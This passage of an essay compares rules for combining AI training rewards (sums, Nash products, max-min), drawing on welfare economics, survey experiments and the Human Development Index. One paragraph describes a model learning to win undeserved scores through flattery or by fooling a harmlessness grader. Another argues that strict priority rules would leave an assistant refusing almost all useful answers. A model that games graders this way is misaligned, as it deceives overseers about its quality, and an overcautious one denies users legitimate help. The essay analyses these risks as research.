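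These results make a good case for normalizing each reward separately, and other researchers have adopted the method. *APE* (2026) uses GDPO to train models that improve prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train models that search for information. But the tool experiment can't separate the benefit of GDPO's finer signal from the effect of its different effective weights. Separating them would require comparing GDPO with a GRPO sum whose weights had been tuned to match.

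GDPO's equal weights aren't neutral either. Suppose safety is a yes-or-no score and a share q of the group's responses are safe. The standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so the gap between a safe response and an unsafe one becomes

1/√(q(1 − q))

If one response in 16 is unsafe, the gap is about 4.1, but if half are unsafe, it is 2. The weight on safety is therefore lowest for prompts where half the model's responses are safe.

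Under GDPO, the other responses in a group can change which of two responses gets the larger advantage. When the group is A, B and C, A's advantage is larger than C's. Adding response E (0.60, 0.05, 0.40), which is no better than B on any objective, reverses that order. E's very low honesty score widens the spread on honesty, so A's lead over C on that objective counts for less. Before the final rescaling, C's advantage is now 1.17 and A's is 0.90. An equal-weight sum of the raw scores would still put A first.

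This breaks the independence condition. Hall and colleagues show that dividing by the range has the same defect. In their example, changing only the third option breaks a tie between the other two. They accept exceptions to the condition if the designer makes them deliberately and can explain them, for instance by naming a fixed benchmark. A developer could similarly calculate each objective's spread once, on a fixed set of responses, and use it throughout training. Whether the model wrote E would then no longer affect the ranking of A and C, but the developer's choice of fixed responses would, because their spread would determine how much each "equal" weight counted.

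## What arguments favour one rule over another?

A developer whose scores share a unit and a zero point can combine them with a sum, a product or a minimum, so they still have to choose a rule. The best-known arguments for each rule come from economics and philosophy. Nearly all of these arguments concern people, so they may not apply to objectives like helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

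Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the largest total well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025) that philosophers such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but assumed, without argument, that well-being should be added up. The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding in a 1955 paper. Mongin and Pivato (2016) credit that paper and an earlier one from 1953 with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty.

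Harsanyi's argument is about lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known chances. He assumes that expected utility theory applies to each person's good. Each outcome has a numerical utility for each person, and one lottery is better for a person than another if its average utility for that person is higher. He makes the same assumption about the overall good. He also assumes a Pareto condition. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Harsanyi's theorem proves that, under these assumptions, overall utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

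Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people, Ann and Bob, that needs very little mathematics. Let each person's utility run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. An outcome has a utility of 0.7 for Ann if it is exactly as good for Ann as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. Write V(a, b) for the overall utility when Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, and set V(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

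- heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0)
- heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b)

Ann has an even chance of a in both cases, and Bob has an even chance of b. The two lotteries are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall. The overall utility of a lottery is an average, which means that

½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

and therefore V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). If Bob stays at 0, a sure outcome worth a to Ann is as good as a chance a of Ann's best outcome, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, and the result is

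V(a, b) = V(1, 0) × a + V(0, 1) × b

This is a weighted sum with weights V(1, 0) and V(0, 1). The addition comes from how averages work and from the assumption that it doesn't matter overall whether Ann and Bob do well on the same toss or on different ones.

### What exactly do we add?

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe how good gambles are for a person, which may not be the same as how well off the person is. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) report Sen's view that Harsanyi's theorems were hardly relevant to social ethics. For example, if utility is the square root of well-being, two people with five units of well-being each have utilities that add up to 4.47. If one has ten units and the other has none, the sum is 3.16. Adding utilities then gives priority to the worse off, which a utilitarian who adds up well-being would not do.

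Mongin (1994) argues that at least one of Sen's objections can be answered. Greaves defends Harsanyi differently in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Greaves argues that "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise using gambles, and that much of the dispute is about words.

Sen's point matters for AI training because a grader's scores are rarely utilities in Harsanyi's sense. A developer could check by asking whether a response that certainly scores 0.5 for harmlessness is as good as a coin toss between 0.1 and 0.9. A developer who prefers the certain 0.5 values the rise from 0.1 to 0.5 more than the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the scores should then be converted to utilities that reflect this preference before they are added.

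If each objective's curve is a logarithm, the total is the logarithm of the Nash product. Harsanyi's theorem therefore does not favour a plain sum of scores over a sum of their logarithms, provided the developer combines the scores of each response and then averages. The theorem does count against using the product itself as the reward. With a = b = 1, the average product is 0.5 for the first coin toss and 0 for the second, but the proof requires the two to be equal. Averaging each response's lowest score gives the same mismatch.

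In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond questioned a different premise, that expected utility theory should apply to society as a whole. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a treatment, there is only one dose, and it would do each of them the same good. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the dose to Ann. But under the theory's independence axiom, adding the same chance of a third outcome to two lotteries doesn't change which of them is better. So if giving the dose to Ann and giving it to Bob are equally good, a coin toss between them is no better than either.

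Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, answers Diamond by including the procedure in the description of the outcome. Ann getting the dose after a fair coin toss is then a different outcome from Ann getting it without one, and can be a better one, so a function of Harsanyi's type can accommodate the preference for the coin toss.

### Nash's argument for multiplying

John Nash was trying to work out what two rational people should expect from a bargain, not what would be best for society. In Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, each person's utility again comes from preferences between gambles, and failure to agree counts as zero for both. The solution has to meet four conditions:

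- No other available bargain is better for both people.
- Changing the units of either person's utility makes no difference.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.
- If the two would choose a certain bargain from a long list, they would still choose it after some of the other bargains on the list became unavailable.

Only the bargain with the highest product of gains meets all four conditions. We can choose the units so that this bargain is (1, 1). No available bargain then has gains totalling more than 2. If one did, the two people could agree to a lottery with a small chance of that bargain and otherwise (1, 1), and the product of their average gains would be above 1. We can therefore construct a larger, symmetrical set that contains all the available bargains and in which the gains still never total more than 2. The first and third conditions select (1, 1)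 from that set, and the fourth condition keeps this choice unchanged when the added bargains are removed.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. The solution is that Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher sum but a product of 56. However, the sum depends on units that Nash calls arbitrary.

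*The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) extends a rule for fair bargains between two people into a standard for judging a society. It assumes an "origin", one of the worst states for everyone, and multiplies together each person's gains over that state. As explained in the last section, an AI assistant has no obvious equivalent of this origin, because a refusal is bad for helpfulness but excellent for harmlessness.

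Nash's fourth condition is the most open to dispute. If someone's best possible outcome disappears from the list, perhaps that person should now expect less. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces the condition with another and obtains a different unique solution, in which both people get the same fraction of the most they could have gained. The Chebyshev rule selects this solution if each target is the best attainable score and each weight is 1 divided by the distance from the zero point to the target. A bargaining argument therefore supports the Chebyshev rule too, and the choice between it and the product depends on what should happen when options disappear.

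### When the bargainers are not people

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's solution to someone unsure which moral theory is true. The theories are the bargainers, and the person's degree of belief in each becomes its exponent in the product. This is probably the closest precedent for bargaining between objectives, since a moral theory isn't a person either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the product does worse than at least one version of the weighted sum.

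One of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objections is that the product is averse to risk in the wrong way. In their example, James wants to give money to charity but doesn't know how much animal suffering counts compared with human poverty. Many people in his position would like to split the money between the two causes. The product seems to favour this, because it gives high scores to options that do reasonably well on both theories. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply it to average values, so it gives the same score if James tosses a suitably weighted coin and gives everything to one cause. Few people who want to split their donation would accept the coin toss as just as good. The product of averages favoured the model that alternates between full answers and refusals for the same reason.

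Their second objection is that the product can give different results depending on whether someone makes decisions together or separately. Suppose Jenny has two unrelated choices to make and is evenly divided between two theories. Under each theory, a different choice matters a great deal and the other matters only slightly. If Jenny considers both choices together, the product favours following each theory on the choice that matters most under it, and the result scores 9 under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If she takes the choices one at a time, the product favours a coin toss for each, and the average score is 0 under both theories. A weighted sum avoids this problem if each theory's values for the two choices add up.

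One possible advantage of the product is that a theory with very high stakes is less able to dominate the decision. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so under a weighted sum, someone who is almost certain that insects feel nothing might still have to devote nearly everything to helping them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the product somewhat more resistant to this, though not immune, and they aren't sure that resistance is desirable. The advantage matters less for scores between 0 and 1, which can't be astronomically large, but it could matter for raw rewards, which often have no upper limit.

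### Rawls's argument for the minimum

In the 1953 paper, Harsanyi considered which society you would choose if you had an equal chance of being any of its members. If you followed expected utility theory, you would choose the society with the highest average utility, which for a fixed population is also the one with the highest total.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue for the worst-case rule. He thought that people behind its "veil of ignorance" would have no basis for assigning probabilities, that they would care little about gains beyond a satisfactory minimum, and that some alternatives could turn out to be intolerable. Under those conditions, he argued, they would choose the principles with the best worst case.

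Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that max-min is absurdly cautious. Suppose you have a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York and a much better one in Chicago that you would have to fly to. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of accepting the better job is death. Under max-min, you should stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash.

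Harsanyi also objected that max-min neglects everyone except the worst-off. In his example, two people have pneumonia and there is enough medicine for one. With the medicine, the first, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, while the second, who has terminal cancer, would live for a few more months. Max-min gives the medicine to the second person, because that person is worse off either way.

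Rawls defended max-min as a rule for the basic institutions of a society, not for everyday decisions, which makes it a poor basis for a reward that grades millions of individual responses. A developer also usually has some idea of how likely each kind of failure is, so Rawls's first condition, that the likelihoods are unknown, rarely holds. The argument for max-min is stronger when a developer has no idea what the weights should be. Max-min then guarantees the best result under the least favourable weights, though Harsanyi would reply that the developer should treat the possible weights as equally likely and maximize the average.

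### What nonlinear rules cost under risk

Harsanyi's theorem implies that any rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum of utilities must break one of the theorem's premises. Which premise it breaks depends on whether the developer combines scores before or after averaging.

Rules that combine the scores of each response can break the Pareto condition for lotteries. In the earlier example of a risky request, a full answer scores (1, 0.1), a refusal (0.1, 1) and a partial answer (0.5, 0.5). A coin toss between the full answer and the refusal averages 0.55 on both objectives, but the product and the minimum both choose the partial answer. If the scores are utilities, both rules reject a lottery that is better for every objective. If they aren't, the higher average may not be better, because a response with a harmlessness score of 0.1 could be far more than twice as bad as one at 0.5.

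Rules that combine averages satisfy that condition but break independence, because they can rank the coin toss above both of its outcomes. This can also lead to choices that are inconsistent over time. Suppose there is an even chance that a fault sends the full answer before the model can act. Otherwise, the model can choose between the refusal and the partial answer. The possible plans look like this in advance:

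| Plan if the fault doesn't occur | Average scores | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | (0.55, 0.55) | **0.3025** |
| Give the partial answer | (0.75, 0.30) | 0.225 |

The better plan is to refuse. But if the fault doesn't occur and the model applies the rule again to its remaining options, the partial answer scores higher, 0.25 to 0.10. To keep to its plan, the model would have to give credit for a full answer that nobody received.

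An ordinary reward also can't fully express some rules for combining average returns. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation and the action taken. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, 2023) proves that a single Markovian reward can reproduce a rule's ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives' average returns. This is consistent with the earlier result that suitable weights can match the product or the minimum on averages, because those weights reproduce the rule's best policy but not necessarily its ranking of all policies. A developer can still reward each complete response with the product or minimum of that response's scores.

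Even a weighted sum isn't always consistent over time. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), Silviu Pitis considers objectives that discount the future at different rates. Suppose two objectives start with equal weights, but one loses 10% of its value with every step into the future and the other loses 50%. At the start, the agent weights scores three steps ahead by 0.729 and 0.125, a ratio of nearly six to one. If it returns to equal weights three steps later, it may abandon its original plan. Pitis proves that, under a set of natural axioms, the combined reward must depend on more than the current situation, and proposes a fix that adds one parameter per objective. The problem hardly matters for an assistant that writes a single reply, but it might for an agent that works on a project for weeks.

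### Are objectives enough like people?

Several of the arguments above apply to people but not to objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which can't be wronged by a low weight. Nash's symmetry condition reflects equal bargaining skill, which objectives don't have. Rawls's argument depends on people not knowing whose position they will occupy, and no one can occupy the position of an objective. Diamond's objection also fails, because giving harmlessness a fair chance of winning a coin toss is no fairer to anyone.

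Diamond's objection was the best reason to prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes. Without it, there is little reason to apply a nonlinear rule to average scores, except for totals such as computing costs, where the average is what matters. Fairness can still matter indirectly when an objective stands for particular people. If helpfulness serves the user and harmlessness protects someone the user wants to defraud, the developer is partly deciding between two people's interests. But the argument then depends on what happens to those people, and a good average score doesn't make up for the harm to someone who is defrauded.

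Objectives are also harder to count than people. If a developer adds a second harmlessness grader that always gives the same scores as the first, and gives it the same weight, the three sedative responses get sums of 2.10 for A, 2.40 for B and 2.35 for C. The sum now selects B instead of A, and the product selects B instead of C, even though the responses haven't changed. Max-min isn't affected, because repeating a score doesn't change the lowest one.

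With the sum or the product, the developer can keep a duplicated objective from counting twice by splitting its original weight between the two copies, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out for duplicate moral theories. Partial overlap is harder to correct. An honesty grader and a harmlessness grader may both penalize a false medical claim, and no one can say exactly how much their scores overlap.

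Overlap also affects the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that any result for Ann can occur with any result for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this assumption harmless in ethics, where we can imagine any combination of results. They note that other proofs do not need it, but that without it the weights may not be unique. For example, if two scores are identical, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same ranking as weights of 1 and 0.

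The most important difference concerns the two coin tosses in the proof. For Ann and Bob, it is at least plausible that only each person's own chances matter. For two objectives, it may matter a great deal whether high scores occur together. Suppose half of one coding agent's programs work and are secure, and the other half neither work nor are secure. Half of another agent's programs work but are insecure, and the other half are secure but don't work. Both agents have the same average on each objective, so a weighted sum ranks them equally. But a customer who needs software that works and is secure would much prefer the first agent, because half of its programs are usable and none of the second agent's are. The product and the minimum also rank the first agent higher if they are calculated for each program and then averaged.

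For other objectives, the opposite preference is right. If the two scores record whether a manual warns of a danger in its text and in its diagrams, a reader may need only one warning. Giving exactly one every time is then better than giving both half of the time and neither the other half. The product and the minimum get this case wrong. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention a similar difficulty within a single life, where measuring well-being by adding up goods such as pleasure and achievement assumes that these goods don't interact.

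The case for a particular rule depends partly on whether success on one objective can make up for failure on another, which can vary between pairs of objectives. It probably can't in the sedative plan in response A, since advice on coming off a drug is worth little if following it puts the person in hospital.

The arguments from risk also still apply when objectives replace people. A developer has to choose between policies whose results are uncertain, and should want plans that the model will have reason to carry out. These arguments favour giving each response a single value and averaging the values. That value need not be a plain sum of the scores, because there is little reason to accept the Pareto condition for lotteries when the objectives interact.

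### Should helpfulness ever make up for harm?

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, reject the weighted sum. They argue that it treats safety and legality as interchangeable with helpfulness, so a high enough helpfulness score can offset a severe violation. They want developers to report each objective separately and, where a priority is absolute, to use constraints or a lexicographic rule, which compares the most important objective first and uses the others only to break ties.

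Their criticism also applies to the product, since gains can make up for any loss that leaves the score above zero. They propose neither the product nor max-min as a remedy. Their experiment, with 91 difficult prompts and four models, measures whether a model notices that a request involves a conflict, a disagreement or missing information, and handles it accordingly. Models did so in only 13.7% of responses. The experiment doesn't compare models trained with different rules.

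A strict lexicographic rule can give up a lot of helpfulness for a tiny gain in harmlessness. If harmlessness comes first, the flat refusal at (0.05, 1, 1) beats a reply at (0.95, 0.95, 0.99), because the refusal scores 1 on harmlessness and the reply scores 0.99. A constraint avoids this by requiring only that harmlessness reach a threshold, but the problem returns when outcomes are uncertain. Almost any useful medical answer has some tiny chance of hurting somebody. If no amount of help can justify any chance of severe harm, the assistant can hardly answer at all, much as max-min would keep Harsanyi's job-seeker in New York. The continuity axiom of expected utility theory rules out such absolute priorities. A developer who accepts a one-in-a-billion chance of a severe failure to get a much more useful assistant has accepted some exchange rate between the two, even if it is extremely high.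 That rate applies to the probability of a severe failure, so accepting it doesn't commit the developer to a constant rate between helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rational agents need not follow expected utility theory and that a utility function may misrepresent values that have no common measure. If two values do lack a common measure, there may be no complete ranking for Harsanyi's theorem to describe. Training on a single reward will still produce a complete ranking, whether or not it reflects anyone's values.

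Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object on practical grounds that, for systems serving many people, maximizing combined preferences is computationally intractable and gives people a reason to misreport what they want. They propose basing AI systems on standards that the people affected can agree on, and they list egalitarian views and prioritarian ones, which give extra weight to the worse off, among the alternatives. The practical objections apply even if one accepts Harsanyi's sum as an ideal, because a rule that is best with honest reports and unlimited computing power may not be best without them.

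Part of this carries over to objectives. A reward model doesn't misreport scores strategically, but training can teach a language model to earn scores it doesn't deserve. If flattery raises response A's helpfulness score from 0.60 to 0.95 without making it more useful, A's sum rises by 0.35, while its lowest score stays at 0.10. If the model instead learns to fool the harmlessness grader, raising that score from 0.10 to 0.60, both A's sum and its lowest score rise by 0.50. A developer worried about undeserved scores therefore needs to know which grader is easiest to fool.

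## Which rule do people choose, and how often do the rules disagree?

Philosophers often test these rules on single cases, such as Harsanyi's two patients with pneumonia. Psychologists and economists have asked many people to choose between options that the rules rank differently. The experiments below are about dividing benefits among groups of people, so they are only indirect evidence about how to combine objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

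### Three proposals for a health department

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine compared the sum and the Nash product directly. They asked people to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. Depending on the scenario, the proposals would reduce waiting times, travel times or the cost of a medical visit, or would lengthen people's lives. Participants saw how much each group would gain and picked the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals saved each group these amounts per visit, in dollars:

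| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | **132,651** |

Moore and colleagues used 18 scenarios in which the sum and the product selected different proposals and 11 in which they clearly selected the same one. In the main set of scenarios, every gain was 1, 51 or 101. They ran four versions of the survey, with 102 people in each. One had no chart, one had a bar chart in which the sum's choice covered the largest area, one had a three-dimensional chart in which the product's choice was the box with the largest volume, and one had both charts.

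| Chart | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the remaining proposal | Chose the shared proposal when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 of 216 | 37 | 63 | 56 of 132 |
| Area | 165 of 216 | 26 | 25 | 97 of 132 |
| Volume | 145 of 216 | 38 | 33 | 85 of 132 |
| Both | 158 of 216 | 24 | 34 | 100 of 132 |

In every version, answers matched the product most often, by a wide margin. Without a chart, 54% matched the product and 17% matched the sum, where guessing would give each 33%. Support for the product was highest, at 76%, with the area chart, which should have helped the sum if the charts had steered people towards the quantity they displayed. The charts may have influenced people in another way, though, because three bars of equal height are easy to spot.

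### What the answers can show

Equal heights matter because, in the main set, the two rules can select different proposals in only one kind of scenario, where one proposal gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third, and another gives 51 to each group. For any other pair of proposals with different totals, the one with the higher total also has the higher product. In these scenarios, participants therefore chose between an equal split and a proposal with a third more total benefit that left one group with almost nothing.

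People could prefer the equal split without doing anything like multiplication, and Moore and colleagues don't suppose that participants multiplied in their heads. Max-min also selects the equal split, as does the power mean for any p below about 0.53. The answers without a chart also suggest that equality itself attracted people, since only 42% chose the proposal that both rules selected when they agreed, compared with 54% who chose the product's proposal when the rules disagreed.

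A second set of scenarios, with gains anywhere from 1 to 101, is more informative because exactly equal splits are rare. The preference for the product over the sum appeared there too.

Moore and colleagues also report a strong preference for the product over max-min, in a chart without counts. Only the second set can test this, because its gains are more varied. When the gains are limited to 1, 51 and 101, max-min sometimes leaves a tie, but leximin ranks every proposal as the product does. With more varied gains, max-min and the product can differ sharply. For example, max-min picks (25, 30, 30) over (20, 100, 100), a choice few people would make.

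Another comparison used a sum with a penalty that grows with the gaps between groups. The penalty's strength can vary from 0 to 1. At 0, the rule is the plain sum. At 1, it ignores the total and rates an outcome that gives everyone 1 as highly as one that gives everyone 51. Whenever this rule and the product selected different proposals, participants preferred the product's. But at strengths of 0.2 and 0.3, the two rules never disagreed, so the data can't show which describes people better. At 0.4, the scenarios where they disagreed account for only 24 answers.

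The wording of the question may also have increased support for the product. Someone asked to find a "compromise" will probably look for an option that gives every group something. When Moore and colleagues gave the same task to language models, the instructions explained that several parties might have to accept slightly less to "best balance the desires of the group". Asking which proposal does the most good might have increased support for the sum.

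The participants were also unusual. All were experienced online survey workers living in the United States, and only 646 of the 3,239 people who took a preliminary chart-reading test passed it. In taking that test, they learned to compare areas and volumes before they saw any proposals.

The language models gave similar answers when the rules disagreed. When given no description of either calculation, GPT-4 chose the product's proposal 63 times out of 72 and never the sum's. When the rules agreed, it chose the shared proposal only 16 times out of 40. These results are mainly of historical interest because current models are far more capable.

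### Earlier experiments, and the step to objectives

Earlier studies had different results. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bruner in which people preferred the distribution with the highest total to the one that was best for the worst-off group. Frohlich and colleagues had found a similar preference. In an experiment by Binmore and colleagues, which included both the sum and the product, it was harder to move participants towards the outcome favoured by the sum.

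These findings are compatible if people want to protect the worst-off, but only when doing so doesn't lower the total too much. They would then often prefer the sum to max-min, and prefer a rule between the two to either one. The size of the loss in the total may explain much of the difference between the studies. The equal split in the main health scenarios kept three quarters of the highest available total, and support for it might have been weaker if it had kept only a quarter.

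These results may not apply to AI objectives. A participant may reject proposal two because it seems unfair to group 1, but fairness to a group isn't at stake when the thing that loses out is an objective such as harmlessness. Moore and colleagues note that the same formulas can describe a conflict within one person, such as wanting a burger while worrying about animal welfare, but that the assumptions may not carry over. A more relevant experiment would show people responses like A, B and C and ask which one an assistant should give.

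### Learning the rule from choices

Developers could also estimate a rule from people's choices instead of testing a few rules chosen in advance. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies how many past decisions it takes to learn what a decision-maker was trying to maximize. One of its examples is a health official who opened and closed schools, restaurants and gyms during the Covid-19 pandemic. The paper assumes that the official was maximizing some power mean of the benefits to different people, and estimates its parameter p and, if necessary, the weights.

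Among the sedative responses, for example, someone who prefers C to both A and B must have a p between about −0.62 and 0.88 if the weights are equal. That range includes the product and excludes the plain average and max-min. Comparisons between other responses would narrow it further.

Two comparisons are enough here only because the weights are known. Otherwise, someone who prefers C to both A and B might be using a plain sum with more weight on harmlessness. To check, a developer can offer the same trade of harmlessness for helpfulness in a safe response and in a dangerous one. Someone who accepts the trade only in the safe response is not using a plain sum.

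Pardeshi and colleagues prove how the number of comparisons needs to grow with the number of people or objectives, d. It is proportional to

log d if the weights are known, and at most d log d if they are unknown

Random errors in the recorded choices raise these upper bounds for a given level of accuracy. If each choice has probability ρ of being recorded the wrong way round, the bound is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 for an error rate of 10% and 25 for 40%. If the decision-maker can give each option a numerical value and the weights are known, the bound doesn't depend on d.

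These results describe how the number of comparisons needed grows, and the guarantees are very cautious. Suppose there are three objectives and a developer wants 95% confidence that the learned rule's error rate in predicting choices is at most ten percentage points above that of the best power mean. The theorem guarantees this after about two million comparisons if the weights are known, and about 20 million if they are unknown. Because the theorem has to cover the worst possible case, a developer would probably need far fewer in practice.

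The method's assumptions may be a bigger obstacle than the number of comparisons. It requires a known, positive benefit to each person from each option. For an AI system, those numbers would be the graders' scores, and errors in them could distort the estimate of p. If a grader scores A at 0.10 for harmlessness but the person choosing considers it only mildly risky, their choice of A will look like tolerance of severe failures. A single p also can't describe someone who is strict about harm and relaxed about unhelpfulness.

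Shapira, Xiong and Singh connect this work to language models in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*. They argue that people find it easier to compare two responses on one objective than to judge them overall. If people choose which objective to compare the responses on, a developer can use those choices to estimate the weights. But a learned rule describes how people decided, so a developer who thinks they decided badly has no reason to copy it.

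### How often the choice of rule matters

If two rules nearly always pick the same option, choosing between them may not be worth much effort. Moore and colleagues counted how often the sum and the product picked different options in their own scenarios and in three existing datasets. Value Kaleidoscope lists the values that support or oppose an action and how relevant each one is. NLPositionality contains ratings of everyday behaviour by people from different demographic groups. The Moral Machine survey asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save.

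| Source | Cases where the rules disagree | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gains drawn at random from 1 to 101 | 172,144 of 999,901 | 17% |
| Gains of 1, 51 or 101 | 162 of 19,657 | 0.8% |
| Value Kaleidoscope | 1,521 of 98,694 | 1.5% |
| NLPositionality | 3 of 291 | 1.0% |
| Moral Machine | 89 of 12,600 | 0.7% |

Value Kaleidoscope is the closest of these to the problem of combining objectives, because its sum and product combine values instead of groups of people. Moore and colleagues treat all the rates as rough estimates, because the rates vary greatly with the shape of the scores.

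A short approximation shows why. When an option's scores are fairly close together,

geometric mean ≈ average − variance/(2 × average)

The second term penalizes uneven scores. For scores of 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.85 and the penalty is only about 0.0015, so the product and the sum can rank two such options differently only if their averages are almost identical. For scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the approximation is no longer accurate, but the exact gap is large, since the average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3.

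Whether the sum and the product disagree depends on how far the scores are from zero as well as how spread out they are. If every gain in the health scenario were 50 higher, proposal two would give (51, 151, 151) and proposal three would give (101, 101, 101). The differences between the groups would be the same, but proposal two would now have the higher product as well as the higher sum. In the Value Kaleidoscope example printed by Moore and colleagues, all the scores lie between 1 and 2, so no score can be less than half of another. This makes the product unlikely to favor a different option from the sum.

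The gap between 17% and 0.8% in the first two rows has another cause. When gains can only be 1, 51 or 101, any two totals are either equal or at least 50 apart, so they are rarely close enough for unevenness to decide the choice.

Dividing all the random gains by 101 would put them between about 0.01 and 1 without changing either rule's choices. A developer whose scores were spread evenly over that range could therefore expect the rules to disagree at the same 17% rate with three objectives and three responses. The rate would usually be lower for a well-behaved model, because most of its scores are high. But the remaining disagreements would include many of the severe failures that make the choice of rule important.

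### The Human Development Index

The United Nations has used both adding and multiplying in its Human Development Index, which combines each country's scores for health, education and income. From 1990 the index was the average of the three scores. In 2010 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) replaced the average with the geometric mean, which ranks countries in the same order as the equal-weight Nash product.

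UNDP's *Human Development Report 2010* explains that poor performance on any dimension would now show directly in the index, and that the dimensions would no longer be perfect substitutes. It adds that health, education and income are hard to compare and that "we should not let changes in any of them go unnoticed". A developer might give similar reasons for multiplying helpfulness by harmlessness.

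The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected to the exchange rates that the new formula implied. For any index that includes income and life expectancy, one can calculate how much extra income makes up for losing a year of life. Let Y be a country's income per person and L its life expectancy, and let Y₀ and L₀ be the values that score zero. The index measures income on a logarithmic scale, so under the geometric mean a year of life is worth

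Y × ln(Y/Y₀)/(L − L₀)

Under the old average, with fixed scales, a year is worth the same percentage of income in every country. Under the new formula, the value of a year falls towards zero as income approaches Y₀, because losing any more income would be a severe failure on that dimension.

*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculates that the index valued a year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. That is a ratio of more than 17,000, although the richest country's income was only 460 times Zimbabwe's. A policy that raised average income in Zimbabwe by 52 cents a year but shortened the average life by a year would increase the country's score. The index's switch to the geometric mean reduced the value it placed on a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries.

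The team behind the index, which included Jeni Klugman and Francisco Rodríguez, defended it. In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez (2010) replied that the index measures capabilities (what people are able to do and be) rather than welfare, so its exchange rates don't put a value on life. On this view, the high figures for rich countries show only that extra income there adds little to people's capabilities. Rodríguez also argued that the change made little practical difference to Africa, whose average score fell from 64.1% of the world average to 62.3%.

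Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this inconsistent. The team had dropped the average because it allowed constant substitution between dimensions, but the rate of substitution is an exchange rate, so if exchange rates meant nothing, this was not a flaw that needed fixing. Ravallion agreed that the old formula was flawed, but preferred an index devised by Satya Chakravarty, which also avoids constant substitution and has less objectionable exchange rates.

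Rodríguez's defence is reasonable for an index that only describes countries. It wouldn't work for a training reward, because the reward determines which changes count as improvements. For an assistant, the corresponding problem arises when helpfulness is close to zero. If a flat refusal scores 0.05 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, a small gain in helpfulness is worth 20 times as much harmlessness under the equal-weight product.

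Both sides could point to evidence, because the two formulas order only about 1% of pairs of countries differently but give very different exchange rates. A low disagreement rate among existing options is therefore weak evidence that the choice of rule won't matter in training, where a model moves step by step towards whichever small change raises the reward most.

Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible exchange rates but that the Human Development Index ranks countries more sensibly. Zambrano identifies the assumptions responsible for each problem and shows how to build an index without them. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, defends making the value of progress on one dimension depend partly on the others, and argues that this need not reduce the priority given to lives in poor countries.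 Exchange rates also depend on the scale used for each dimension. By the formula above, a lower zero point for income would have raised the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe under the same rule.

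## What happens when language models are trained with different rules?

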